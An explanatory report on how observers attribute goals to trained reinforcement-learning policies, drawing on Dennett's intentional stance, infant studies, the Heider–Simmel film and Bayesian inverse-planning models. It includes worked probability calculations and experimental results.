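# Explaining Trained Agents by Their Goals, and When the Explanation Misleads

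## Trained policies and what it means to give one a goal

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting what an agent does by an outcome the observer thinks the agent is pursuing. People do this with one another all day without noticing, and they also do it with dogs, cartoon shapes and machines. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. When its battery light comes on and it turns towards the kitchen, its owner expects it to head for the docking station there and moves a bin out of its way. The owner can predict where the cleaner will go by guessing its goal, without knowing anything about its software.

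That guess is also easy to check, because an engineer wrote the code that sends the cleaner to its dock. Many newer robots and game-playing programs learned their behaviour in training, and nobody wrote code that specifies their destination. Observers make the same kind of guess about them but have much less to check it against.

### Policies, rewards and unfamiliar situations

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to what it does. For example, a robot's policy might take in a camera image and a battery level and output a command to the wheels. For a very small problem, the policy can be a table with one row for each situation. In a robot or a game-playing program, it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with anywhere from thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. Much of the difficulty with attributing goals to agents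 starts with the fact that this definition doesn't include a goal. A psychologist could call any policy a set of stimulus-response associations, so under this definition an agent that persistently seeks exits and one that only has reflexes are the same kind of object.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy chooses actions in an environment, often a simulated one, and the environment returns a number called the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward over the long run become more likely. Nobody labels the correct action in advance, and an action may reduce the reward now and increase it only many steps later. For example, the designer of a maze-running program might award one point for reaching the exit and deduct a hundredth of a point for every step. After enough attempts, training produces a policy that takes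 a short route to the exit.

People in the field commonly say that the reward defines the agent's goal. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". They also place the computation of reward in the agent's environment, because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. Calling the reward the agent's goal hides the fact that the learning algorithm uses the reward. After training, designers often freeze the policy and run it without any reward, and the maze-runner still runs mazes. So the reward explains how the policy came to be, but the finished policy may not represent or pursue the reward.

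When a trained policy is put to use, it faces situations that its training didn't cover. Researchers call this distribution shift. If every training maze had brown walls and an exit somewhere in the north wall, then a maze with blue walls is a shift, and so is a maze with its exit in the south. A high training score gives the designer no direct evidence about how the policy will behave in either maze, because no reward depended on what it did there.

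An airliner's crew can read on a display that the autopilot is holding an altitude or turning to a selected heading. An engineer wrote a control law for each mode, and the display shows which law is in force. A pilot can misunderstand a mode, but the correct description is in the manual. A neural policy trained to go straight from observations to actions has no such list of modes. The same function runs in every situation, and nobody divided it into named parts, so the maze-runner has no "search" mode or "go to exit" mode. An operator, meaning an observer who must also supervise the machine or step in, still needs a description short enough to act on. The operator therefore has to come up with one, and "it is trying to get to the exit" is the obvious candidate.

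### What an observer adds: the stances

The best-known account of such descriptions comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting a system, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, one works out what the system is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the system will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock malfunctions or someone fills it with liquid helium, the design stance fails and only the physical stance will help.

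The intentional stance is for cases where even the design is out of practical reach. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The observer infers these beliefs and desires from what a sensible agent in that position would have, rather than by looking inside the system. Dennett gives the example of chess, where a position may allow a great many legal moves but only half a dozen or so worth considering. Assuming that the opponent is sensible narrows the prediction to those few, even when it cannot pick out one.

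A trained policy doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The physical stance, or its computational equivalent, can be applied unusually completely, because every number in the network is stored in a file and an engineer can calculate the exact output for any input. But that amounts to running the policy, and it doesn't summarize what the policy will do on untried inputs. The problem with the design stance is less obvious. People designed the reward, the training mazes and the learning algorithm, but not the policy itself. Reasoning that "they built it to find exits, so it will find exits" assumes that training gave the policy its designers' intention, which is what is in doubt. The remaining options are the intentional stance or something that assumes less.

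Developmental psychology offers a thinner notion of a goal. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" cites the outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" cites a state of the chicken that existed before it set off. We can give the first answer without attributing a mind to the chicken. It relates the action, the goal state and the physical constraints through what Csibra and Gergely call the principle of rational action. Under this principle, a goal state explains an action if, and only if, the observer sees the action as the most justifiable one available towards that state, given the constraints. They call this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), they state the principle in terms of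 efficiency, so that actions bring about goal states by the most efficient means available.

Csibra and Gergely's evidence came from infants watching computer animations. A small circle repeatedly approached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle. After the experimenters removed the rectangle, infants of nine and twelve months looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took a straight path they had never seen. Longer looking is the usual sign that something has violated an infant's expectation. If the infants had simply expected more of the same, they should have looked longer at the straight path. Csibra and Gergely concede that such a result cannot rule out that the infants attributed desires to the circle, but they argue that the infants did not need to.

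For most purposes, an observer of the maze-runner needs only the teleological stance. The runner went left because the exit is to the left and the corridor on the right is closed. This explanation refers to the maze, the exit and the efficiency of the move. It can fail when the observer and the agent register the world differently. Csibra and Gergely name false belief as a case where the teleological stance breaks down and the richer, mentalistic one takes over. A maze-runner whose sensors reach only three squares will walk past a shortcut that an observer can see from above. The observer must then either call the move irrational or attribute to the runner something like a belief that there is no shortcut, since its sensors don't detect one.

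The two stances also suggest different ways to intervene. Someone who attributes desires and beliefs to an agent can try to change them by informing, promising or pleading, while someone who sees only an outcome, a setting and efficient action can change only the setting. The maze-runner's operator is limited to changing the setting, for example by shutting a door.

### Four things a goal is easily confused with

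For predicting behaviour, a goal is an outcome that a policy tends to bring about even when the obstacles change, because its actions change too. This differs from the designer's purpose, which a machine can fail to serve, and from reward, which is part of training. A habit is a response that past success has attached to a situation, and it persists when the success stops. A fixed rule maps inputs to actions without mentioning any outcome. This report calls a policy a device if such a rule describes it better than any goal does.

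The distinctions are harder to apply than they look. The standard test case is the thermostat, which philosophers have argued over for decades. Dennett is willing to say that it turns off the boiler once it comes to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature. He also says that this attributes far too much to the thermostat, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the content of its "belief" depends almost entirely on what somebody has wired it to.

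In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposes a "unity condition", under which a goal explanation is justified by grouping facts that a mechanical explanation leaves separate. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers all and only those episodes. "It wants food" does cover them. By that standard the thermostat has a weak claim to a goal, because one rule, which closes the switch below 65 degrees, covers everything it does. If the wire to the boiler is cut, the switch closes and stays closed, and nothing else happens, because the thermostat has no second way of warming a room. Saying that its goal is a room at 65 degrees is true enough and harmless, but it adds no predictions to those the rule already gives. The rule agrees with the designer's purpose because an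 engineer chose it to serve that purpose. The thermostat was not trained with rewards and has no history from which a habit could form.

Dennett rejects a sillier case on similar grounds. One could treat the lectern in a lecture hall as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put is always right, but it is worthless because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

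The next test case is an animated film that Heider and Simmel (1944) showed to undergraduates in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. For about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The triangles make contact, the disc goes into the rectangle, and the large triangle follows it. Eventually the two smaller figures leave and the large one breaks the walls. The figures were cardboard cutouts on a lit glass plate, photographed after each small displacement. Heider and Simmel apologised for using a few human words in their own summary of the action, because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow.

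Three groups watched the film. The first, of 34 students, was asked only to write down what happened in it. One student wrote almost entirely about shapes, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the actions of animate beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The second group, of 36 students, was asked to interpret the movements as the actions of people and to answer questions such as why the two triangles fought. Of these, 35 described the large triangle with words like aggressive, mean or bullying, and 33 said that the disc entered the house for protection or out of fear. Half the group explained the fight as two men quarrelling over a woman. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards, and all but two of them still reported human actions, though their stories varied much more.

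The only purpose in the film belongs to the two people who moved the cardboard. The film contains no reward, habit or policy, because the triangle responds to nothing. If Heider and Simmel had removed a wall from one frame, the triangle would have kept bumping along the path they had already photographed. The students' accounts fit everything on the screen but would have failed at the first change to it. Agreement among observers, even when nearly unanimous, therefore gives information about the observers and which patterns of movement lead them to see a goal, but none about whether the thing they are watching has one.

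The maze-runner lies between these cases and is harder to judge. Its designer wanted a machine that could get out of mazes, and the reward was one point at the exit minus a penalty for each step. Several quite different policies could have resulted. One might keep close to the right-hand wall, which leads out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer one. This is a fixed rule, and we can recognize it because the policy goes down dead ends. Another might have stored the routes through the training mazes, which is something like habit. If someone closes a corridor on a familiar route, this policy will push against the barrier. A policy that takes the shortest open path in mazes it has not seen before, and finds another way when someone blocks the first, does better on Bennett's condition, because its turns have little in common except that each brings it nearer the exit.

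The maze policy's behaviour may be enough evidence that it has some goal well before it is enough to identify that goal. In training, the exit was always an opening in the north wall, so "get to the exit", "get to an opening" and "get to the north side and look for a gap" lead to nearly the same moves in every maze the policy has seen. Researchers found a similar ambiguity in an agent they trained on the platform game CoinRun. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

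Dennett's thermostat example suggests that this uncertainty should shrink as a system becomes richer. As the thermostat gains an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear, some knowledge of geography and a way of buying fuel, the mechanism could be doing fewer and fewer jobs, until only one interpretation is practical. Dennett sees no sharp threshold between thermostat and person. The suggestion is reasonable for a system whose many connections to the world all affect what it does. But a neural policy may receive a rich camera image and use very little of it, and an outside observer cannot see how much it uses.

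### Goal talk, belief in a mind, and rationality

People who say that the vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen may not mean it literally. Datteri borrows a distinction from Thellman and Ziemke, who study how people understand robots, between the mental states people attribute to robots and the mental states they believe robots really have. Knowing which states people attribute to a robot does not settle which ones they believe it has. The owner who moves the bin is using talk of goals to predict what the cleaner will do, and may reject the idea that it has a mind.

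The separation is a little harder to maintain than it sounds. If attributing a desire to a robot means believing that the robot has it, then everyone who sincerely attributes one is committed to its existence. Although a sentence can be non-literal, it is hard to see what a non-literal belief would be. So an owner who says the cleaner wants to recharge, but denies that it has a mind, must be doing something other than believing it has that desire. The owner may believe some non-mental fact that makes the sentence apt, for instance that the battery circuit has triggered the return routine. The owner may be playing along with a fiction, as people do when they say where Sherlock Holmes lived. Or the owner may be assuming that the cleaner wants to recharge in order to predict what it will do, as a mathematician adopts a premise to see what follows. It is hard to distinguish these with a questionnaire,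 because people would tick the same sentence in all three cases.

Dennett's own position is hard to classify. Datteri reads the intentional stance as instrumentalist, meaning that the observer treats the system as if it had beliefs solely to explain and predict its behaviour. Much of Dennett's writing supports that reading. But in *True Believers* he also maintains that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He argues that adopting the stance is a free choice, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact about the system. On his account, someone who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone, without seeing that he was placing an order, would have missed a real pattern. For trained policies, the claim that success is objective is more useful, because an engineer who is certain that the maze-runner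 has no mind can still infer the wrong goal and mispredict where it will go.

Datteri's own 2026 argument is about a different distinction, between attributing mental states and attributing rationality. Dennett's intentional stance does both, and Datteri argues that either can be done without the other.

Suppose two people both credit the vacuum cleaner with a belief that its battery is low, a belief that the dock is in the kitchen, and a desire to recharge. The first assumes that it will do whatever is most rational given those states. The second assumes only that if it desires to recharge and believes the dock is in some room, it turns towards that room. Both predict that it will turn towards the kitchen. But the second person can add other regularities, such as that under certain conditions the cleaner makes a complete turn and stops, and then their predictions will differ. The second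 person attributes a mind to the cleaner without assuming that it is rational.

One can also treat a system as rational without attributing a mind to it. Datteri's model for this is the psychologist John Anderson's "rational analysis", in which the analyst specifies a system's goal, models the environment using only features the system can access, assumes some minimal limits on computation, and then derives the optimal behaviour. This approach allows us to say that a thermostat's goal is to keep the temperature within a range without implying that it desires anything. If Csibra and Gergely describe infants correctly, infants do an informal version of the same analysis.

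The distinction matters because predicting what an agent will do depends on assuming it is rational. In Datteri's example, a pedestrian at a crossing may be quite sure that an approaching driverless car "wants" not to hit anyone, but whether to step out depends on whether the car will act on that reliably. Datteri objects that research on human attitudes to robots mostly measures whether people attribute mental states, by asking them to choose between a mentalistic and a non-mentalistic sentence about a picture. A person can choose the mentalistic sentence every time without having any particular view about what the robot will do next.

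An explanation that relies on rationality has to define it. Dennett declined to do so. Csibra and Gergely define it as using the most efficient means available. This definition is narrow, but it is usually enough for something that moves through space, and it lets an observer make predictions specific enough to turn out wrong.

### Three meanings of "default"

Writers on this subject often say that people's default is to explain things by goals. "Default" can mean at least three things, and writers regularly offer evidence for one meaning as if it supported the others.

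Giving something a goal can mean describing it that way unprompted. Heider and Simmel's first group is the classic evidence, and it is good evidence because the instruction mentioned neither persons nor purposes. But the result is sometimes overstated. *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) describes viewers of the 1944 film as "almost inevitably" seeing rational agents with intentions, desires and beliefs. The 1944 report supports "almost inevitably" for seeing animate beings, but Heider and Simmel did not count how many viewers mentioned beliefs, and only 19 of the 34 students produced a connected story.

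It can mean the explanation people give most often, across many occasions and with other kinds of explanation available. How often they give it depends on who is watching, what they are watching and which options the researcher gave them. All 36 people in Heider and Simmel's second group spoke of persons, but the instructions had told them to do so, so their answers can't be used to measure this.

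People can go on explaining things by purpose after they have been taught otherwise. The best-known study of this is about nature, not agents. Bostonia's *The Natural Design Default* (2013) reports that the psychologist Deborah Kelemen, with Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston, asked 80 scientists at leading American research universities to judge the truth of statements about why natural objects and events occur, some at speed and some with no time limit. Physical scientists officially reject explanations by purpose for such things. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013) found that they accepted more of the unwarranted ones under time pressure, while staying accurate on control items. Undergraduates and members of the public showed the same shift. The scientists accepted fewer such explanations overall than these groups, so education had some effect.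 A second experiment found no difference between scientists and humanities scholars, which suggests that the effect did not come from scientific training in particular.

This is decent evidence that people can keep a habit of explaining things by their purpose through years of instruction, and fall back on it when they are in a hurry. It does not show that a person will keep a specific belief about a specific machine after someone explains that it is false, because asking what a mountain is for differs from asking what a robot is trying to do, and a general education differs from a correction aimed at one belief.

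Someone can have the default in one of the three senses but not the other two. A robotics engineer may exclaim that the robot wants the door, then write a log that mentions only sensors and controllers, and stop talking about doors entirely once she learns that the network responds to bright rectangles. She has the default only in the first sense. The third sense matters most for someone supervising a machine, because training and warnings are the usual remedies for a wrong expectation, and a default that survives them needs a different remedy.

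### From watching to predicting

Let G stand for some outcome, such as reaching the exit. The reasoning that takes an observer from what a policy has done to what it will do has three steps:

1. The behaviour is efficient for G.
2. So the agent has the goal G.
3. So the agent will pursue G in new situations.

People seem able to take the first step from early infancy. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested 60 infants in three experiments. In the first, infants watched a red ball with eyes and a smile leap efficiently over tall barriers to reach a blue cone. Then a very low barrier appeared. The infants looked for about 16 seconds on average when the ball made one of its familiar high leaps and about 11 when it made a new, low hop, which suggests that they expected the efficient hop. In the third experiment, the ball first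 made its high leaps with nothing in its way, and infants still expected the low hop once there was a low barrier to cross. They had not seen the ball move efficiently before, so they must already have expected efficiency.

An adult who has the same expectation of a trained policy will tend to see its movements as efficient and look for the outcome that would make each one efficient. Formal models of goal inference, known as inverse planning, treat that search as a calculation of probabilities.

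The second step is weaker than it seems. Datteri, summarising Anderson, notes that any behaviour optimises some potential goal or other, and that identifying the actual one requires constraints from outside the behaviour. For a human being, Dennett's starting list of basic desires (survival, food, comfort and so on) already excludes nearly all the candidates. Nothing equivalent exists for a maze-runner. People tend to fill the gap with what they know the designers wanted, and so describe the policy in terms of the designers' purpose. The step can also fail outright, when the efficient behaviour came from stored routes and the policy has no goal at all.

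The practical value lies in the third step, and the infant studies include a small example of it. When the experimenters removed the rectangle, the infants expected the circle to pursue the same end by a new path. According to Dennett, people who reason this way about each other are seldom badly wrong because evolution has shaped human beings to believe roughly what they ought to believe and to want roughly what they ought to want, which makes the intentional stance towards a person "a safe bet". With a thermostat, the stance works because an engineer designed the device. With a trained policy, the grounds for confidence come from training, and they extend over the range of situations it covered and some uncertain distance beyond. Somebody who has watched the maze-runner succeed in a thousand mazes with northern exits has excellent evidence about the next northern exit but much weaker evidence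 about a southern one. The explanation "it wants to get out" predicts success in both cases and doesn't show that the evidence is weaker for the second.

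## How observers infer a goal from movement: inverse planning

When the maze-runner turns left at a junction, an observer can ask, for each place it might be heading, whether left was a sensible way to get there. A place becomes a better guess if the turn brought the runner nearer to it, and a worse guess if the turn made it harder to reach. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning because the observer works backward from what the agent did to a goal that would have made it a good plan.

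Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) expressed this reasoning as equations in *Action understanding as inverse planning* and tested them against people's judgments. They started from the teleological stance, in which an action depends only on the goal and the surroundings. They then added degrees of confidence and allowed for agents that sometimes take a wrong step.

### The calculation

The observer first needs a description of the agent's situation. Baker and colleagues use a Markov decision problem, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, what each action leads to, and what each action costs. In their mazes, the state is the agent's position, the walls and the possible goals. The agent can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares that a wall doesn't block. A step north, south, east or west costs 1, and a diagonal step costs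 √2 because it is longer. Staying still also costs 1, so an agent with a goal has a reason to keep moving. The costs stop at the goal, so the best plan is the shortest path. The same format can describe golf, where every stroke costs 1 and a difficult shot may land in any of several places.

For a goal g, let Q_g(a) be minus the total cost that the agent should expect if it takes action a now and then carries on to g. An action that begins a short route has a Q near zero, and one that begins a long route has a large negative Q. The observer assumes that the agent picks its action by a softmax rule:

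P(a | g) = exp(β Q_g(a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(a′)), summing over every action a′ open to the agent

The number β measures how deterministic the agent is. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely whatever the goal. When β is very large, the agent almost always takes the best action for its goal. In between, small detours are somewhat unlikely and large ones very unlikely. If the model did not allow for detours, a single wrong step would rule out a goal permanently.

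Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives P(actions | goal), the probability that an agent with that goal would have moved in this way. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, or how likely the observer thought the goal was before the agent moved. The sign ∝ means the observer rescales the results to add up to 1 over all the goals under consideration. The walls and distances affect every term because they determine which routes are short.

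To predict the agent's next move, the observer works out what it would do under each goal and takes an average, weighted by how probable each goal now is:

P(next actions | actions) = Σ P(next actions | goal) × P(goal | actions), summing over goals

### A worked example

Suppose goal A is four squares north of the agent and goal B is four squares east, with no walls. To keep the arithmetic short, this example compares only a step north and a step east. Going north leaves 3 steps to A and 5 to B, and going east leaves 5 to A and 3 to B. The step itself adds the same amount to either path, so it cancels out.

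Let β = 1. An agent heading for A goes north with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), which is 0.88. An agent heading for B goes north with probability 0.12. If the observer starts with equal priors, one step north raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.88.

The agent goes north again. This leaves 2 steps to A and 6 to B, whereas going east would have left 4 to each. The difference is again two steps for either goal, so this step, like the last, multiplies the odds on A by e², or about 7.4. The odds are now about 55 to 1, and the probability of A is 0.98. A third step north has a predicted probability of 0.98 × 0.88 + 0.02 × 0.12, or 0.87.

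The observer's confidence depends on how efficient they assume the agent is. The same step north would raise the probability of goal A to only 0.73 with β = 0.5, but to above 0.99 with β = 3.

Inferring a goal lets an observer predict what the agent will do in a new situation. If somebody moves the agent to a square from which A is four steps west and B is four steps south, the observer expects a step west, again with probability 0.87, although the agent has never gone west before. Imitation-style prediction assumes no goal and predicts that an agent will do what it did in similar situations, so it gives no reason to expect a step west. But the formula carries the goal over to the new situation without testing whether it still applies. It also divides all the probability among the listed goals, leaving none for the possibility that the agent has no goal.

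### Four versions of a goal

Baker and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a woman walking down a street who suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a fixed destination. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may have had an errand to do first, such as posting a letter, and is now on her way to her next goal. They turned these explanations into three models:

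- The single-goal model assumes that the agent has one destination until it gets there, so any odd movement must be noise.
- The changing-goal model lets the agent switch after any step, with a probability γ.
- The subgoal model lets the agent pass through some intermediate place on its way to the final goal, and assigns a prior probability κ to its doing so.

They also included the last-move heuristic, which guesses that the agent is going wherever its latest move pointed. This is equivalent to the changing-goal model with γ set to 1, because if an agent may have a new goal after every step, its earlier steps give no evidence of its current one.

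In the worked example, these models disagree if the agent goes north once and then east. Under the single-goal model, the two steps cancel out, so A and B return to 0.50 each. The last-move heuristic uses only the step east and gives B 0.88. The changing-goal model falls between them, giving B 0.67 if γ = 0.25 and an agent that switches draws its new goal from the equal priors.

### Three experiments with aliens

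In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool watched films of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and nine high. Letters marked three possible goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the dot's way, solid in some mazes and with a gap in others. Each film paused partway, and the viewer chose the likeliest goal and rated how likely the other two were relative to it. Varying the wall, the path, the position of C and the pausing point produced 99 films.

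In their ratings, people took account of routes that the dot could have taken but didn't. When the dot went around a solid wall, they considered A and B about equally likely, because the shortest route to either went around it. When the wall had a gap that would have led straight towards B and the dot still went around, they considered B less likely.

These gap films distinguish the models best. At one point the dot's latest moves fit goals A and B equally well, but it had earlier gone around the wall instead of through the gap. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The last-move heuristic gave them nearly equal probabilities because it ignores the earlier path. If the dot then turned clearly towards B, people switched to B at once, while the single-goal model still gave A the higher probability.

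In the second experiment, sixteen people saw a whole path and then judged which goal the dot "had in mind" at an earlier point, over 95 films. The single-goal and subgoal models assume one final goal throughout, so they must predict the same goal for every point on a path, but people's judgments differed from point to point.

The third experiment tested whether people could predict an agent's path from its earlier ones. Twenty-three people saw up to four complete paths, one at a time, to a single visible goal. After each, they considered the same agent at a new starting point and judged which was more likely, a direct path or one through a particular intermediate square. They came to expect the indirect path when earlier paths had repeatedly bent at that square and the wall didn't explain the bend. This expectation was stronger when the detour was longer and when more paths shared the bend.

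The table gives the correlation between each model's output and people's average ratings. Baker and colleagues fitted each model's parameters on some of the films and measured the correlation on others, so that models with more parameters would not have an unfair advantage.

| Model | Experiment 1: goal now | Experiment 2: goal earlier | Experiment 3: next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
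| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The single-goal model failed in Experiment 3 because it always predicted the direct path. The changing-goal model and the last-move heuristic had to be extended to predict paths at all, and they then did poorly because they treated each bend as a change of goal and so predicted more arbitrary changes.

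*Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier study by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, found the same growth of confidence in a simpler setting. Sixteen observers watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from various starting points. When every run passed through the same unmarked spot, observers at first expected the mouse to run directly to the cheese from a new starting point. With each further run, they became more confident that it would visit the spot again. The model behaves the same way because its prior favours simple goals, and repeated detours gradually outweigh the prior.

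The same study uses this idea to explain a control group in the infant experiments. These infants watched a shape make its curved jumps with nothing in the way, and later looked equally long at curved and straight paths. In the model, the unnecessary jumps raise the probability of a more complex goal, such as reaching the other object by way of a particular point, so neither path is surprising. This explanation fits poorly with Liu and Spelke's third experiment, where infants still expected efficient movement after seeing needless leaps.

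### What the alien experiments leave open

The results are good evidence that people don't assume an agent keeps the same goal for a whole path. They allow for the agent changing its goal, and for a subgoal if its detours are consistent enough. The value of γ that best fitted Experiment 1 was 0.25. Taken literally, this means an agent with a 25% chance of redrawing its goal after every step, which would go ten steps without a redraw only about 6% of the time. Knowing its current goal would then help little in predicting distant moves. But when people had to predict in Experiment 3, they relied on a stable destination and subgoal.

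The fits are weaker evidence that people carry out anything like the full calculation. In Experiment 1, the last-move heuristic came within 0.01 of the best model. The difference is statistically significant but depends almost entirely on the gap films. On most paths, an agent's latest move points the same way as its whole history, so a viewer who extended that move would usually give the same answer as one who did the full calculation. Experiment 3 is a better test because the heuristic did much worse there.

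The experiments also can't show whether people would have attributed goals to the agents without prompting. The experimenters told participants they were watching members of an intelligent alien species. In Experiment 1 they added that each alien was moving towards a different goal, and in Experiment 2 that the aliens generally moved towards the lettered goals. So participants only had to decide which goal an agent had. Baker and colleagues describe deciding whether something is an intentional agent as a separate inference, and suggest modelling it with another layer of probabilities that compares intentional with non-intentional explanations of the same motion.

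Different models matched people's judgments best in different experiments, which might look like choosing the winner after the fact. Baker and colleagues address this by calculating how well each model explains the films themselves, without using people's ratings. The same models come out best, with the changing-goal model ahead in Experiments 1 and 2 and the subgoal model ahead in Experiment 3. The researchers suggest that people choose the kind of goal that suits what they have seen. This is plausible, but the calculation pools all the films in an experiment, whereas a participant would have had to work out the right kind of goal along the way.

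### What the agent can see and believe

All these models assume that the agent knows the whole maze, so when a short-sighted agent misses a shortcut to its goal, they treat the miss as evidence against that goal.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to such cases. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck parked nearby. A building hides the other parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees a Lebanese truck in the far spot, and turns back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had thought a Mexican truck was probably parked behind the building. An observer who considered only outcomes in the scene could not reach this conclusion, because no Mexican truck appears in the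 film.

The extended model replaces the Markov decision problem with a partially observable one, in which the agent sees only what is in its line of sight and updates its beliefs accordingly. For a single action A, the observer calculates

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

Here D is the agent's desires, S is the situation and P is what the agent sees. B covers the agent's belief before looking, B₀, and after, B₁. From right to left, the terms are the observer's prior, the probability that an agent in that situation sees P, the probability that seeing P changes its belief from B₀ to B₁, and the probability that an agent with that belief and those desires takes the action. The observer therefore has to infer beliefs and desires together. For example, the student's walk around the building is evidence that he wanted something there only if he believed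 it might be there.

Sixteen people rated the agent's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such films. The full model's correlation with their ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the agent always knows the truth reached 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs, and a version in which movement carries no penalty reached 0.75 and 0.10. A heuristic based on the direction of motion, with ten weights fitted to the ratings, reached 0.77 for beliefs, about the same as the full model, but only 0.62 for desires.

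The 0.91 result for desires comes almost entirely from differences between seven types of film, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and comes back". Within each type, the model's predictions for individual films had almost no relation to people's desire ratings. For beliefs, the model did track how small differences in layout affected people's ratings.

In a second experiment, 176 people watched an agent search for its favourite food cart. They couldn't see the carts, so they used the agent's movements to rate how likely each possible arrangement was. The full model reached 0.91, against 0.61 for the motion heuristic, 0.63 for the version with an all-knowing agent and 0.46 for the version without costs. People make the same kind of inference when they slow down because the car in front has braked for something they can't see. The inference depends on the other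 agent having seen something and responded sensibly to it.

Baker and colleagues left five of their original 78 scenarios out of the first analysis because the agent's behaviour was inconsistent with rational agency. That is reasonable in a test of how people explain sensible behaviour, but the impressive fits therefore don't show how people interpret behaviour that no rational agent would produce. A trained policy might behave that way. They also raise the possibility that people overextend the method, assuming that others act rationally in areas of life where they don't.

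### Costs and rewards

So far the goal has been a place, and the only question has been which one. People also judge how much an agent wants something, and they do it partly by looking at what the agent will put up with to get it. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that from early childhood people assume that agents choose the plan with the greatest utility, where

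utility = reward − cost

The reward in this formula is the benefit the observer supposes the agent will get, which need not be related to the reward used to train a policy. An observer who knows an agent's choices and either its costs or its rewards can infer the other.

Five-year-olds can make both inferences. In one experiment, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally close, and cookies when the cookies were closer. Although it had chosen each snack once, the children said that it preferred crackers, which it had chosen when distance made no difference. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and another liked both the same. The experimenters put the crackers on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had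 tried to climb.

It can be hard to tell whether someone values an outcome or the action that leads to it. A person may walk a long way to reach a shop or because she likes walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people start by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other explanations only when this one fails. This assumption is risky for trained policies. A maze-runner trained without the step penalty would have much less reason to hurry. An observer who saw it pass a nearby exit and walk to a distant one might conclude that it strongly preferred the distant exit, when the extra distance carried little or no penalty.

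Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say their proposal describes people's intuitive theory of how others act, not how people really act. Economists' utility theory fails to predict human choices in many important settings, but the intuitive version can still be useful in everyday life, much as intuitive physics helps people catch a ball even though it is partly wrong.

### Agents that make mistakes

The softmax rule allows for occasional slips, but it still assumes that the agent has worked out the whole route correctly. People often fail to do this, for instance when they leave the house without their keys and lock themselves out. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models such cases with an agent that may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or carry out an action it did not intend.

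They tested the model on a puzzle in which an agent tries to collect one of three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key works only once. In one film, the agent uses a key to open the first of two doors to the red gem without first collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second. Human viewers identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, though they knew the agent could no longer reach it. The standard softmax model assigned less probability to the red gem at that moment and more to the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. Under that model, an agent that wanted the red gem would probably not have wasted its key.

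Across 16 such films and 18 viewers, the model that allows for mistakes had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgments. In a second task, where an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, the correlation was 0.86 with 27 viewers. When the agent built "paer", people guessed that it was trying to spell "pear". The softmax model rated "reap" as more likely because it needed fewer moves to complete.

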